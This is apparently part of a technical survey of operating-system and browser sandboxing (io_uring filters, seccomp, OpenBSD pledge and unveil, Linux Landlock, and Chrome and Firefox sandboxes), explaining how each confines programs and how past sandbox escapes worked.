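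The io_uring code was still young in 2023. Koczka credited its developers with prompt and thorough fixes, including the transfer of the whole implementation from Linux 5.15 to the older 5.10 series, but still considered it safe only for trusted components. Three more years of fixes should have helped, but the code keeps changing. According to the Linux kernel change log *kernel/linux.git/io_uring/net.c, branch v7.2-rc7* (2026), developers replaced the queues that schedule io_uring's internal work in June 2026 and added new options for network traffic. In July they repaired the sending code, which an earlier improvement to the receiving code had broken. The 2023 figures don't measure how far io_uring has matured since, but its age alone is not much reassurance while developers are still rewriting central parts.

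A commenter on Hacker News also defended io_uring on the grounds that it mostly provides operations Docker permits anyway and cannot, for example, mount a file system, but conceded that its many vulnerabilities were a good reason to disable it in containers. The defence also depends on a long allowlist like Docker's. If a program should only read and write descriptors it already holds, access to io_uring would allow it many more operations.

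### Filters for individual io_uring operations

Linux can now filter io_uring operations one by one, though not with seccomp. An older mechanism let a program create its queues in a disabled state, list the permitted operations and then enable the queues. That was of little use to a container manager, which has to restrict other people's programs. In a July 2020 design discussion archived by Openwall (2020), one developer said the mechanism was starting to sound like seccomp and suggested a BPF hook instead.

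More than five years passed before Axboe's *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026) added filters to io_uring in the same simple BPF language that seccomp uses. Torvalds merged them on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c* (2026), and they became part of Linux 7.0. A process can install a filter that applies to all queues it creates afterwards, and its child processes inherit the filter. As with seccomp, later filters can only tighten the rules, and an unprivileged process must first set no_new_privs. Each filter covers one type of operation. The liburing Manual's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* describes a flag that refuses every operation without a filter, which turns the set of filters into an allowlist.

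These filters can check some things that seccomp cannot, such as the flags that a program passes to openat2 in memory. Since a change in May 2026 for Linux 7.2, they can also check the internet address and port for a connection. A filter could therefore let the file-sending program connect only to its own server, provided that the program connects through io_uring and seccomp blocks the ordinary connect call.

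The program cannot change the address between the check and its use, because the kernel copies the data from the program's memory before the filter runs and then acts on the same copy. Watson suggested a similar approach in 2007, in which the kernel would receive all of a call's arguments as one bundle so that a security check and the operation would use identical values. This was difficult for ordinary system calls because they fetch their arguments at many points in the kernel, whereas io_uring already had a preparation stage that collected them.

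The filter still does not receive the file's name. It also runs after the preparation stage, so the code for that stage stays in the attack surface even for operations that the filter refuses. A sandbox that permits io_uring needs two lists that agree. The new filters add nothing to an existing seccomp policy until someone writes the second list, so refusing io_uring_setup is still simpler for a program that does not need the speed.

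### Proposals for filters that follow pointers

Developers have long wanted *deep argument inspection*, which would let a seccomp filter read the memory behind a pointer. Jia and colleagues included it in their experimental version of seccomp based on extended BPF. They added new functions for reading a program's memory because the existing ones did not prevent the race. The new functions either copy the argument into memory that only the kernel can reach or stop the program from changing the original until the call is over. To prevent people from using filters to spy on other programs, the kernel would let a filter read a program's memory only if the filter's owner could have attached a debugger to that program.

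Besides reading arguments, the same design could keep a record of earlier calls and limit how often a program repeats one. This could stop attacks on kernel bugs that require many repeated calls, such as a 2016 flaw in keyctl. Other bugs depend on two calls running at the same time, and a filter could make one wait for the other. Administrators could then block an attack before a kernel fix was ready, without denying the call altogether.

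Protecting the original memory is hard to get right. Watson examined CerbNG, a FreeBSD security tool that made the relevant pages read-only during a call, and found several ways around the protection. For example, a page may be reachable at more than one address, and the kernel has to protect all of them. The protection can also crash legitimate programs when another thread tries to write unrelated data on the same page. Copying the memory instead avoids these crashes but takes time, and the kernel must reliably use the copy everywhere it would have used the original.

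The kernel developers' worry about the attack surface of extended BPF applies here too. For systems that deny extended BPF to unprivileged programs, Jia and colleagues provided a setting that reserves their filters for privileged processes. This would suit most container managers but not an unprivileged program that confines itself. Axboe chose classic BPF for io_uring partly because containers often restrict extended BPF. Seccomp also still uses classic BPF, and its filters still cannot follow pointers.

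Even a perfect copy of a file name would not prevent semantic races, in which the name stays the same but comes to refer to a different file. To prevent these, Watson recommended moving the check from the system-call boundary into the code that uses the object, where the kernel can hold a lock on the object during both the check and the operation. Watson had helped design a FreeBSD framework that works this way and so had a stake in the recommendation, but the argument does not depend on FreeBSD. Linux Security Modules take the same approach. When a hook runs for an open request, the kernel has already followed the path and found the file.

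## Allowlists of named promises and file paths: pledge, unveil and Landlock

If a check runs deeper in the kernel than seccomp, it can use what the kernel has already determined about a request, such as which file a path refers to. OpenBSD and Linux both let ordinary programs set up such checks for themselves. On OpenBSD, *pledge* limits the kinds of operation a program may use, and *unveil* limits the files it can reach. Linux's *Landlock* limits access to files and network ports, along with some interactions with other processes.

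### Promises in place of system calls

pledge first appeared in OpenBSD 5.9. It sorts the kernel's functions into about three dozen groups, and a program names the groups that it will still need. Each name is a *promise*. According to OpenBSD's *pledge*, the manual page for the call, the promise `stdio` covers 71 system calls. With these, a process can use descriptors it already holds, manage its own memory and read the clock, among other things. Opening files for reading takes a further promise, `rpath`, and making internet connections takes `inet`.

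If a program attempts an operation outside the groups it named, the kernel normally kills it with a signal the program cannot catch. Where possible, the kernel also saves a copy of the program's memory to help the developer find the cause. A program can call pledge again later, but only to give up promises. With an empty list, the only system call it can make is the one to exit, which is enough for a pure calculation on memory shared with another process.

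The first call to pledge also prevents a process from creating executable memory unless it has the promise `prot_exec`, which makes it harder for an attacker to introduce new machine code. Whatever promises the process has, the kernel also ignores the setuid bit when the process changes a file's permissions. Nix's seccomp filter was meant to enforce the same setuid rule but failed when Linux added the system call fchmodat2. OpenBSD's developers maintain the rule and the system calls together, so they can apply it to a new call before releasing that call.

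### A program that gives up promises as it runs

Suppose the file-sending program now reads the server's name from a configuration file, sender.conf. On OpenBSD it could confine itself in three stages:

```
1  pledge("stdio rpath dns inet", NULL)
2  read the server's name from sender.conf and open report.txt
3  pledge("stdio dns inet", NULL)
4  look up the server's address and connect to it
5  pledge("stdio", NULL)
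6  copy report.txt to the server, close both descriptors and exit
```

An attack is most likely at line 6, because by then the program is exchanging data with another machine. If a malformed reply lets an attacker run instructions inside the process, an attempt to open the user's private keys will kill the process. So will an attempt to contact a different machine, because the process can no longer create an internet socket, and `stdio` permits `sendto` only when it names no destination. The attacker can still read the rest of `report.txt` and send the server anything in the process's memory.

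The program is more exposed in line 2, because `rpath` lets it read any file its user can read and it still holds `inet`. If an attacker took over the program through a malicious sender.conf, pledge alone would not stop the attacker from sending the private keys to another machine.

A Linux programmer could build the same stages by stacking seccomp filters, but would have to list the system calls for each stage, including those the C library makes on the program's behalf. Line 4 alone makes the library read several system files and open its own sockets.

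### What the kernel decides for the programmer

To look up a server's address, the C library reads /etc/resolv.conf, which names the DNS servers to ask, and /etc/hosts, which lists some addresses directly. By line 4 the program has given up `rpath`, so its own code cannot open either file. The `dns` promise still lets the library open both, along with two others that list network services and protocols.

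The library also has to contact a DNS server, which it does through a special type of socket, SOCK_DNS, that works only with port 53, the standard port for DNS. A program that holds `dns` but not `inet` can therefore look up names but cannot open an ordinary connection. This narrows the attacker's options, though the attacker can still send data out of the machine inside the lookups.

Other promises work similarly, giving a program the result it needs without letting it freely choose which files to read. `getpw` lets the library read the user account database. `stdio` alone lets it read time-zone files, so a program that cannot otherwise open files can still print the local time.

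A program needs the `exec` promise to start another program. The second argument of pledge, *execpromises*, sets the new program's initial promises. If the calling program has never set this argument, the new program starts without restrictions, whereas seccomp filters survive execve. Linux needs the no_new_privs marker because a surviving filter could make a setuid program misbehave. OpenBSD avoids this problem by dropping the restrictions or, when execpromises are in force, by refusing to start setuid programs.

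The default is convenient but risky, because an attacker who takes over a process with `exec` and no execpromises can start a command shell that pledge does not restrict. A careful programmer either sets execpromises or gives up `exec` before handling untrusted data.

If a program started with execpromises requests more promises in its first call to pledge than its parent granted, the call fails. The `error` promise makes the kernel ignore the extra promises and report success. It also makes forbidden operations return an error code instead of killing the process, so the program may be able to continue without them, as with seccomp's ERRNO action.

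### The end of tmppath and the new __pledge_open

Exceptions for particular files are hard to get right, and OpenBSD reworked them in early 2026. The `tmppath` promise had given programs limited access to temporary files without wider access to the file system. OpenBSD (2026) removed it in March, and Theo de Raadt, the project's founder, began the commit message by writing that it "goes away because it sucks". De Raadt and Bob Beck had invented unveil after failing to extend `tmppath` to files in general, but they kept the old promise for years because removing it looked complicated. When the developers tried, they removed it from OpenBSD's own programs in about two weeks, and they also fixed 18 third-party packages.

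The usual replacement for tmppath is to unveil /tmp and then request the ordinary promises to read, write and create files. *drop tmppath from got-notify-http* (Polo, 2026) describes this change in a small program that sends notifications over the web. The program could previously read any file that its user could, but after the change it could read only the contents of /tmp and one file of security certificates. Polo regretted that the program had to keep read access to /tmp even after creating its temporary file, but considered this better than access to everything.

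The same patch changed how the kernel recognised the special files. Previously, the kernel simplified each path before comparing it with its list, which according to de Raadt caused a problem "a little bit like a TOCTOU" (a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race). Simplifying a path as text can produce a path to a different file from the one the kernel would reach by following the original, for instance if a directory in the path is a symbolic link. The kernel now compares the path as the library wrote it, and rejects paths that use ".." to leave the time-zone directory.

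Before OpenBSD 7.9, any code in the program could open the special files with the ordinary open call. That version, released on 19 May 2026 (OpenBSD, 2026), added a separate call for them, *__pledge_open*, reserved for the C library. The call works even if unveil hides the files or the program lacks the `rpath` promise. A program cannot pass the resulting descriptors to another process or use them to change a file's permissions. The release announcement describes the descriptors as read-only, but according to the manual page they also allow writing to the terminal and to /dev/null, which discards all data.

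The `__pledge_open` call bypasses the usual pledge and unveil checks, so an attacker could try to use it to reach forbidden files. The kernel checks that the call comes from the C library, but an attacker who controls a process can jump into the library's code and supply a different file name. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) tests this attack on a file that unveil had hidden. The jump worked, but the kernel refused to open the file because it compares the name with a fixed list and, for most entries, also checks for the matching promise. The author judged the design "pretty solid" for users other than the administrator.

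The fixed list is therefore the main protection, and an attacker who gets past the check on the caller gains access to only a few harmless system files. One build option for very small kernels omits the list to save space and trusts the library's file names. The author suspected that the attack might work there but could not compile such a kernel to test this.

### How unveil hides the file system

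unveil, which first appeared in OpenBSD 6.4, closes the gap in line 2 of the example. Each call takes a path and a string of up to four letters:

| Letter | Permission |
|---|---|
| r | read |
| w | write, change attributes, and connect to a local socket at that path |
| x | execute |
| c | create and remove |

The first call hides the whole file system except for the path it names, and later calls reveal more. Before line 1, the program could reveal its two files:

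```
unveil("/home/ann/sender.conf", "r")
unveil("/home/ann/report.txt", "r")
```

If an attacker then tries to open the private keys in line 2, the kernel reports that no such file exists, and the process keeps running. If the attacker tries to open report.txt for writing, the kernel kills the process, because the pledge in line 1 omits `wpath`, the promise for writing. If the program held `wpath`, the attempt would fail with "permission denied", because the path is visible but its permissions lack the letter w.

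The program has to lock the list, because an attacker could otherwise add to it with later calls to unveil. Calling unveil with two NULL arguments locks it. A call to pledge that leaves out the promise `unveil` has the same effect, so line 1 of the example already locks the list.

If two rules cover the same file, the more specific one applies. A backup program could unveil /home/ann for reading and then unveil /home/ann/.ssh with an empty permission string, which hides the private keys. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the kernel tracks a directory itself but tracks a file by its name within a directory. An unveiled file therefore stays visible to the program after being deleted and recreated, but if another program deletes and recreates an unveiled directory, the new directory is hidden.

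This makes unveil awkward for programs that depend on many files, including files their libraries open. OpenBSD advises developers to unveil whole directories in many cases, because programs can misbehave badly when files disappear. It also calls hiding parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept". For this reason the list does not survive execve, and unveil confines only programs whose developers have added it to the source code.

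### Building a Landlock policy

Unlike SELinux or AppArmor, Landlock does not need an administrator to write the policy. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how any process can restrict itself. For the file-sending program, the steps are as follows:

1. The program creates a *ruleset* and lists the kinds of action it will control, which Landlock calls *handled rights*. Here they could be reading, writing and executing files, and connecting over TCP.
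2. It adds a rule that allows reading for report.txt. The rule refers to the file by an open descriptor, so it keeps pointing to the same file if the name changes.
3. It adds a rule that allows TCP connections to port 443.
4. It sets no_new_privs, for the same reason as with seccomp.
5. It enforces the ruleset with the call landlock_restrict_self.

From then on, an attempt to open the private keys fails with "permission denied". The process cannot remove the policy, and its future children inherit it, even after execve. A process can have up to 16 layers of policy, including inherited ones, and a request must pass all of them as well as the usual file permissions. Landlock also stops a confined process from escaping by using debugging calls to take over a process with wider access.

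Write Hᵢ for the rights that layer i handles, and Gᵢ(o) for the rights that its rules grant on the object o or on any directory above it. Landlock lets a process use the right r on o if, for every layer i,

r ∉ Hᵢ or r ∈ Gᵢ(o).

The second half is an ordinary allowlist, but the first half means that a layer has no effect on actions it does not handle. The ruleset above does not handle UDP, for example, so an attacker could still send data from report.txt to any server that accepts UDP. The one exception is moving or linking files between directories, which every ruleset denies unless a rule allows it.

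Landlock's developers chose this default so that a kernel update could not make an existing sandbox stricter and break the program inside it. As with a denylist, however, when Linux gains a new right, a policy written earlier leaves that action open until someone adds the right to the policy's handled rights.

The formula also explains a difference from unveil. If one rule grants read access to /home/ann, that includes the private keys in /home/ann/.ssh, and no other rule in the layer can exclude them, so the developer has to list the permitted subdirectories instead. Salaün recommends attaching rules to narrow directories in any case, partly because a directory then keeps the same rights when it is moved.

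### Why a check on the file avoids the pointer problem

A monitor like Janus read the file name from the program's memory, and the kernel later read it again. With Landlock, the race between threads A and B from the earlier example goes differently:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A calls openat with the address of a file name |
| 2 | The kernel copies the name into its own memory |
| 3 | The kernel follows the copied name to a file |
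| 4 | Landlock looks for rules on that file and on the directories above it |
| 5 | The kernel opens the same file or refuses |

If B changes the name before step 2, the kernel copies the new name, and Landlock checks the private key and refuses access. If B changes it after step 2, the change has no effect on the call. Either way, Landlock checks the same file that the kernel would open. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives this as the reason for leaving all path rules to Landlock, although its sandbox for AI agents also has a seccomp supervisor that could read file names.

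The same order of events defeats the moved-directory trick, in which a path that seemed to stay inside /tmp led to the real /etc/shadow. By step 4 the kernel has reached that file, so Landlock looks for rules on /etc/shadow, /etc and the root directory, and a rule for /tmp does not help the attacker.

A confined process might instead try to move a forbidden file into a directory where the process has more rights. Landlock refuses any move or link that would increase the access rights to a file. In some arrangements of mounted directories, a process could get around this check by moving a directory out of the part of the tree where Landlock looked for rules. Landlock now checks both the old and new locations to fix this. Checking the file itself removes the race over the name, but the kernel still has to determine correctly where the file is.

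### What each version of Landlock added

The first version covered only some operations on files. Programs can ask the kernel which version of the interface it supports:

| Version | What a program can newly do |
|---|---|
| 1 | restrict opening, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | allow moves and links between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | restrict truncation, which deletes the end of a file |
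| 4 | restrict TCP connections and listening, by port |
| 5 | restrict commands to device drivers through ioctl |
| 6 | block signals, and connections to some local sockets, beyond the sandbox |
| 7 | control which refusals the system logs |
| 8 | apply a policy to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | restrict connections to local sockets that have file names |
| 10 | restrict UDP traffic, by port |
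| 11 | set no_new_privs and enforce the policy in one step |
| 12 | restrict the use of capabilities and namespaces |

Wang and Zheng match version 6 of Landlock's interface with Linux 6.12 and version 7 with Linux 6.18. The interface has grown quickly since then. The June 2026 edition of Salaün's *Landlock* goes up to version 10, and the October edition includes version 12.

The additions for local sockets and UDP closed serious gaps. Many background services take commands through a local socket, and a confined program that can connect to one may be able to make the service do things the program is not allowed to do itself. Before version 10, a program whose policy restricted TCP could still send data over UDP. In their May 2026 paper, Wang and Zheng had to handle UDP in their supervisor because the version of Landlock available to them did not yet cover it.

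On many Linux systems, an ordinary process can create a user namespace and receive every capability inside it, which exposes kernel code otherwise reserved for administrators. The no_new_privs marker does not prevent this. Since version 12, a Landlock policy can list the capabilities a process may use and the types of namespace it may create or join. To create a network namespace, a process under both lists needs that namespace type on one and CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the other. Under these lists, Landlock denies any capability or namespace type that a later kernel adds, so here it does treat new features as an allowlist would.

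Developers cannot know in advance which kernel their program will run on. Salaün recommends that the program check the Landlock version and leave out whatever the kernel does not support, since a partial sandbox is better than none. But the same program may then have its UDP traffic restricted on one machine and unrestricted on another, with no visible sign of the difference. Sandlock is stricter and refuses to run with any Landlock version older than 6. That suits a tool whose main purpose is confinement, but a document viewer could hardly refuse to run on old kernels.

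### What Landlock still leaves open

Salaün lists several groups of calls that Landlock cannot yet restrict, including stat, chmod and chown, which changes a file's owner. The confined file-sending program could therefore use stat to check whether the user's private key exists. It could also use chmod to make the key readable to other accounts on the machine, even though it could not read the key itself. A seccomp filter can prevent this by refusing chmod and related calls altogether, provided the program never needs them.

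Files already open when the policy takes effect stay usable, as with seccomp. The network rules cover only ports, so a process allowed to reach port 443 on the intended server can also reach port 443 on an attacker's. In Sandlock, the supervisor enforces rules about particular hosts by copying the address, checking it and making the connection itself.

Like other security modules, Landlock does little to reduce the attack surface, because a process can still make every system call. Wang and Zheng therefore install a seccomp filter after Landlock to block calls that no Landlock right covers.

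### Coarse promises compared with lists of calls

Pledge prevents several mistakes that are easy to make in a seccomp filter. The programmer does not have to check the processor architecture or compare both halves of a 64-bit register. A misspelt promise makes pledge return an error.

On OpenBSD, a programmer can allow name lookup with one promise, `dns`, which takes much less work than writing Landlock rules or a seccomp filter for it. Salaün's example Landlock policy for DNS has three rules, which allow TCP connections to port 53, UDP messages to port 53 and the automatic choice of a local port for the UDP replies. A complete policy would also need rules for the files that the C library reads, and a seccomp filter would have to allow all the system calls involved.

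However, a program receives more calls than it needs. `stdio` allows 71 calls, while the allowlist for the OpenSSH process mentioned earlier has about 26. `stdio` includes waitid even for a program that never starts another process. A seccomp filter could block waitid for such a program, but pledge cannot. A Linux bug in waitid once let attackers escape from containers, and if OpenBSD's version of any call in `stdio` has a bug, almost every pledged program can reach it.

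Other promises are just as broad:

- `inet` permits a program to accept connections as well as make them, from or to any address.
- `proc` lets a program create child processes, and also send signals to other processes.
- `unix` lets it connect to a local socket at any path, even without permission to read or write files, unless unveil restricts the paths.

A programmer who needs only some of the system calls in a promise cannot define a smaller one. OpenBSD's developers decide whether to split a promise, and each split would make the list longer and harder to use correctly. The simpler list is probably better for most programs, because programmers are more likely to write a policy that takes a few minutes than a precise one, so more software ends up protected. It is less suitable for programs such as web browsers, which attackers target with newly found kernel bugs and whose developers have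 the resources to write a detailed filter.

Promises also stay correct over time because one project maintains the kernel, the C library and the basic programs. When the developers introduced __pledge_open, they could change the kernel and the library in the same release, and programs that used the library to look up a name or print the time did not have to change. On Linux, separate projects maintain the kernel and several C libraries. If a new version of a library opens files with openat2 instead of openat, a seccomp filter that lists only openat may break the program. SerenityOS also develops its own kernel and C library, and *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS* describes it as the second system to adopt the two mechanisms.

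Depending on one project also has drawbacks. OpenBSD's security update of 4 March 2026 removed the `tmppath` promise from a version already in use. Any program that still requested it would get an error from pledge, so people who had compiled affected packages had to adapt and rebuild them before restarting their machines. OpenBSD could find and repair the 18 packages in its own collection, but not software that others had written for private use. Linux has far more such software, and Landlock's rule that a kernel update must not tighten an old policy protects it from this kind of breakage.

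The mechanisms also differ in whether a launcher can apply them to a program that wasn't written to use them. A launcher can set seccomp filters or a Landlock policy and then start such a program. It can also restrict the program with pledge, through execpromises, but the kernel may kill the program the first time it makes a system call the promises don't allow. It cannot use unveil this way, because the new program starts with the whole file system visible.

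## How browsers confine the code that handles web pages

A single allowlist for a whole web browser would permit most of what an attacker wants, because the browser has to open the user's files, contact any server on the internet and start other programs. Browser developers therefore split the program into several processes and restrict each one separately, a technique known as *privilege separation*. OpenSSH does the same, which is why the allowlist for its network process can be so short.

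In Chrome, *renderer* processes parse web pages, run their JavaScript and draw the result. They have almost no direct access to the rest of the machine. To open a file or a network connection, they send a request to the *browser process*, which runs with all the user's rights and acts as a *broker*. It checks each request and, if the request is allowed, performs the operation itself. Ostia's agent was also a broker, but Ostia confined existing programs, whereas Chrome's developers could design both the renderer and the broker.

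### Which code goes into the sandbox

Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, explain how they divided Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google built Chrome, between a browser process and renderers. Most browsers of the time ran as one process, so a bug in an image decoder could give an attacker all the user's rights. Chromium's designers put nearly all the code that parses untrusted data into the renderer. Even for a website's small icon, the browser process only downloads the file and sends it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns a plain bitmap.

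To test the division between the renderer and the browser process, Chromium's designers took 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, 38 would have been in the renderer, 11 would have been in the browser process, and five fit neither. Eight of the 11 came from passing badly checked input to system calls. More sandboxing would not have helped with those, because some part of the browser has to make the calls. The designers were assessing their own work, and they concede that counting vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure.

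The original design was meant to stop attackers from stealing files, logging keystrokes and installing malware. It did not protect websites from each other, so an attacker who took over a renderer could read the user's cookies for every site. Chrome later added *site isolation*, which keeps pages from different sites in different renderers.

### One download, from the page to the disk

Suppose the user clicks a link to report.pdf. In the design that Barth and colleagues describe, the request takes this route:

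1. The operating system delivers the click to the browser process, which forwards it to the renderer because the click landed on the page.
2. The renderer finds the link under the pointer and sends the browser process a message with the link's address. It uses a channel that it already holds, so it does not have to open anything.
3. The browser process checks the type of address. Every renderer may request web addresses, but most may not request addresses that begin with "file:", which refer to the user's own disk.
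4. The browser process fetches the data and directs it to the download directory. It rejects certain dangerous names, such as Desktop.ini, which Windows treats as settings for a folder.
5. The browser process asks the kernel to create the file and write the data, on Linux with calls such as openat and write.

Chrome has since moved network traffic into a separate process, but the renderer still depends on other processes to access the disk. In step 5, the kernel checks only whether the user may write to that directory. It has no information that a web page caused the request, so the checks in steps 3 and 4 must be correct.

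Uploads need a different rule because no one can predict which files a user will want to send. When the user picks a file in the upload dialog, the browser process records that this renderer may upload it. Picking the file grants permission, so Chrome does not need a second dialog to confirm it. A compromised renderer can upload only the files the user has chosen.

Before Chrome's first public release, Chromium's XML parser had a flaw that let a page include the contents of any address, and the renderer passed these requests to the browser process unchecked. The browser process refused requests for local files but fetched pages from other websites, because renderers may legitimately request any web address.

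### Two layers on Linux

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes a layer that removes resources from the renderer's reach and another that reduces the kernel's attack surface.

For the resource layer, Chrome starts the renderer in new process and network namespaces, where it cannot see processes outside its sandbox and has no route to the internet. Chrome also changes the renderer's root directory to an empty, read-only one, leaving no files to open by name, and drops any inherited capabilities. An ordinary user normally lacks the rights to do all this, so Chrome gets them by creating a user namespace on modern kernels and by using a small setuid program on older ones.

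The second layer is a seccomp filter. It could not easily do the first layer's job, partly because Chrome runs several kinds of process under different filters. A renderer that took control of a process with a looser filter would escape its own restrictions. A filter can block the most obvious method by refusing ptrace, but Linux also exposes processes as files under /proc, and a filter cannot read file names. The first layer's namespaces and empty root directory block such methods without a separate rule for each.

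The filter consists of a baseline that several kinds of process share and some additions for renderers. These are typical rules from the desktop version:

| System call | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read, write | permit | the renderer works with descriptors it already holds |
| openat | return an error | file access should go through the browser process |
| clone | permit new threads, return an error for new processes | the renderer needs threads but no child processes |
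| clone3 | report that the call does not exist | its options are in memory, where the filter cannot check them |
| kill | permit signals to the renderer itself | signals could disrupt other processes |
| ioctl | permit three commands, crash on any other | the call leads to many device drivers |
| ptrace, keyctl | crash | a renderer has no need for them |
| any unlisted call | crash | nobody has examined it for this use |

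Chromium returns an error for clone3, which makes the C library fall back on the older clone, whose flags are passed in a register. It also returns an error for sendfile, which copies data between descriptors inside the kernel, because programs can use read and write instead.

Some permissions exist for a single feature. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web pages, may need more address space, so Chromium lets renderers call setrlimit to change their resource limits. The developers accepted this because a process cannot raise a maximum limit again after lowering it.

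To crash a process that makes a forbidden call, the filter uses seccomp's TRAP action, which triggers Chrome's signal handler. The handler records the call in the crash report and ends the process. TRAP also helps with compatibility. Some C libraries turn a permitted request about an open file into fstatat, which can also take a file name. The handler turns it back into the permitted form.

The permitted calls still run kernel code, and researchers have attacked the kernel from inside Chrome's sandbox through bugs in waitid and the MSG_OOB socket option. Landlock could add another check on files. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, Chrome does not use it yet, but the developers would like to.

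### Windows: a token that fails every check

On Windows, Chrome relies mainly on the system's own access checks. Each process carries a *token*, which lists its user and groups, and most objects carry a list of who may use them. Windows can add a second list to a token and then grant access only if the object's permissions allow it under both of the token's lists. *A new approach to browser security* (Chromium Blog, 2008) explains that Chrome puts only the NULL user on the second list. Nobody gives that user permission for anything, so almost every attempt to open an object fails.

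Some things have no access list, and Chromium's *Sandbox* describes how Chrome deals with them:

- A *job object*, which sets rules for a group of processes, stops renderers from using the clipboard and starting other programs.
- A separate, invisible desktop keeps renderers from sending messages to the user's other windows, which Windows would deliver without a security check.
- A further restriction on the token, called an AppContainer, blocks network access.

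USB sticks in the old FAT32 format remain a gap, because that format stores no access lists.

Like Landlock, these access checks do little to reduce the attack surface. According to the Chromium project, Windows has no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling kernel services in general. Windows can, however, block all calls to win32k.sys, the part of the kernel that manages windows and graphics. Blocking them in renderers, as Chrome does, removes a large group of calls but is much coarser than the Linux filter.

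Code in a renderer may still expect to open a font or another file through the normal Windows functions. For compatibility, Chrome's sandbox library patches these functions to send the request to the broker, which compares the file name with a list of patterns. Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* shows such rules for the Windows font folder. Security does not depend on the patches, because if an attacker bypasses them and calls the kernel directly, the renderer's token fails the access check.

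### macOS profiles and Firefox

Apple's *Seatbelt* lets a process confine itself with a *profile*, a short program that lists what the process and its children may use. A profile can name files, system services and individual system calls. As with Landlock, descriptors opened before the profile is applied keep working, so in Chromium's early design a renderer opened what it needed and then applied the profile before it received any web content.

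During that start-up phase, Apple's libraries ran without restrictions and acquired resources that Chrome's developers had not listed. A new version of macOS could add more without anyone noticing. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, describes a replacement that also applies a profile during start-up, so the developers have to list every resource.

A sandbox profile can let a process connect to a service without restricting the requests it sends. Chrome's graphics process needs WindowServer, the macOS service that draws windows, so its profile allowed the connection. The security firm PWNAI reports in *CVE-2026-106378* that the process could also send keystrokes over this connection, so code inside the sandbox could type commands into the desktop as if it were the user.

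Mozilla's Firefox uses much the same sandboxing mechanisms as Chromium. On Windows, it includes Chromium's sandbox library and can switch off the win32k calls. On macOS, it also passes a policy to Seatbelt, as Mozilla's *Sandbox/Mac/Debugging* shows. On Linux, Mozilla writes its own filter policies using Chromium's tools. Mozilla's code translates older combined calls such as socketcall into the separate operations they stand for, so that one policy works on different processor designs. Firefox also has its own system for passing messages between processes.

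### The broker's messages as a second allowlist

Chrome's processes communicate mainly through a system called Mojo. Its interface files define the messages that a renderer can send, and Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares these messages to system calls, with the browser process in the role of the kernel. The messages form an allowlist in the sense given earlier. Each message type is an entry in the set A, and code in the browser process has to implement the condition C_s on its arguments.

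That condition is easy to forget because an uncompromised renderer never violates it. *IPC Reviews* gives the example of a message that contains a web address and returns the cookies for it. A normal renderer requests cookies only for the page it is showing. If the browser process relies on that, an attacker who controls a renderer can request the cookies for the user's bank. The browser process has to check the address against its own record of what that renderer may access.

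The code that handles a message can also contain ordinary memory bugs. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* (2020) describes one in the code that handled a renderer's request to check whether the user had installed an app belonging to the current website. The request was harmless, but supporting it added code to the browser process, which has full rights. The process could keep using its record of part of a page after freeing that record's memory, which let a compromised renderer escape the sandbox.

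### A handle that changed its meaning

In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky found attackers using a different kind of broker flaw against media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traces the flaw, CVE-2025-2783, to how Chrome managed Windows *handles*, which resemble file descriptors. Sandboxed processes cannot pass handles to each other directly, so the broker copies them on request.

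Windows also has special values that look like handles but whose target depends on where they are used. The value -1 means "the current process" and -2 means "the current thread". If a renderer sent -2, the broker treated it as the renderer's handle. But when the broker used the value, it referred to the broker's own thread in the browser process, so the broker returned a real handle to that thread. With that handle, the attackers could run code outside the sandbox.

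This resembles the semantic races that Watson described, except that it required no race, because the value's meaning depended on who used it. Chrome's code already rejected -1, so the developers knew about one case of the problem. But the check was a denylist with a single entry, so it let the other special values through.

Firefox's developers then found a similar pattern in their own message code. Mozilla (2025) fixed the flaw within days and rated it critical, although it affected only Windows. A second logic flaw in Mojo, CVE-2025-4609, earned its reporter $250,000, according to SecurityWeek. Gough expects only logic bugs to remain once developers have fixed the memory bugs, according to the summary of a talk on both Chrome flaws, *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*. A safer programming language would not have supplied the broker's missing check for -2.

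### How many bugs an attacker needs

Because of this design, an attacker usually needs at least two bugs, one to take over the renderer and another to escape the sandbox. Security researchers call the combination a *full chain*. Fixing either bug breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

There are exceptions. A Red Hat tracking entry by Arunesh (2026) lists several flaws that Google fixed in one Chrome release in July 2026. To exploit one of them, in the code that draws page layers, an attacker first had to control the renderer. Another, in the code that connects Chrome to the system's display, could potentially let a malicious page escape the sandbox on its own, according to the flaw's description. Both received the highest severity rating. An attacker who takes over only the renderer can still steal data from the site it is displaying.

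Browser bugs have become less common in detected attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. The Google researchers see this as a sign that hardening browsers works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. The count covers individual bugs rather than full exploit chains, which investigators often recover only in part. In the Russian case, Kaspersky obtained the sandbox escape but not the renderer exploit.

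Each of the 2025 browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined depended on a particular operating system or on particular hardware. Two used flaws in graphics libraries for particular makes of phone chip, and the browser's developers do not control those libraries.

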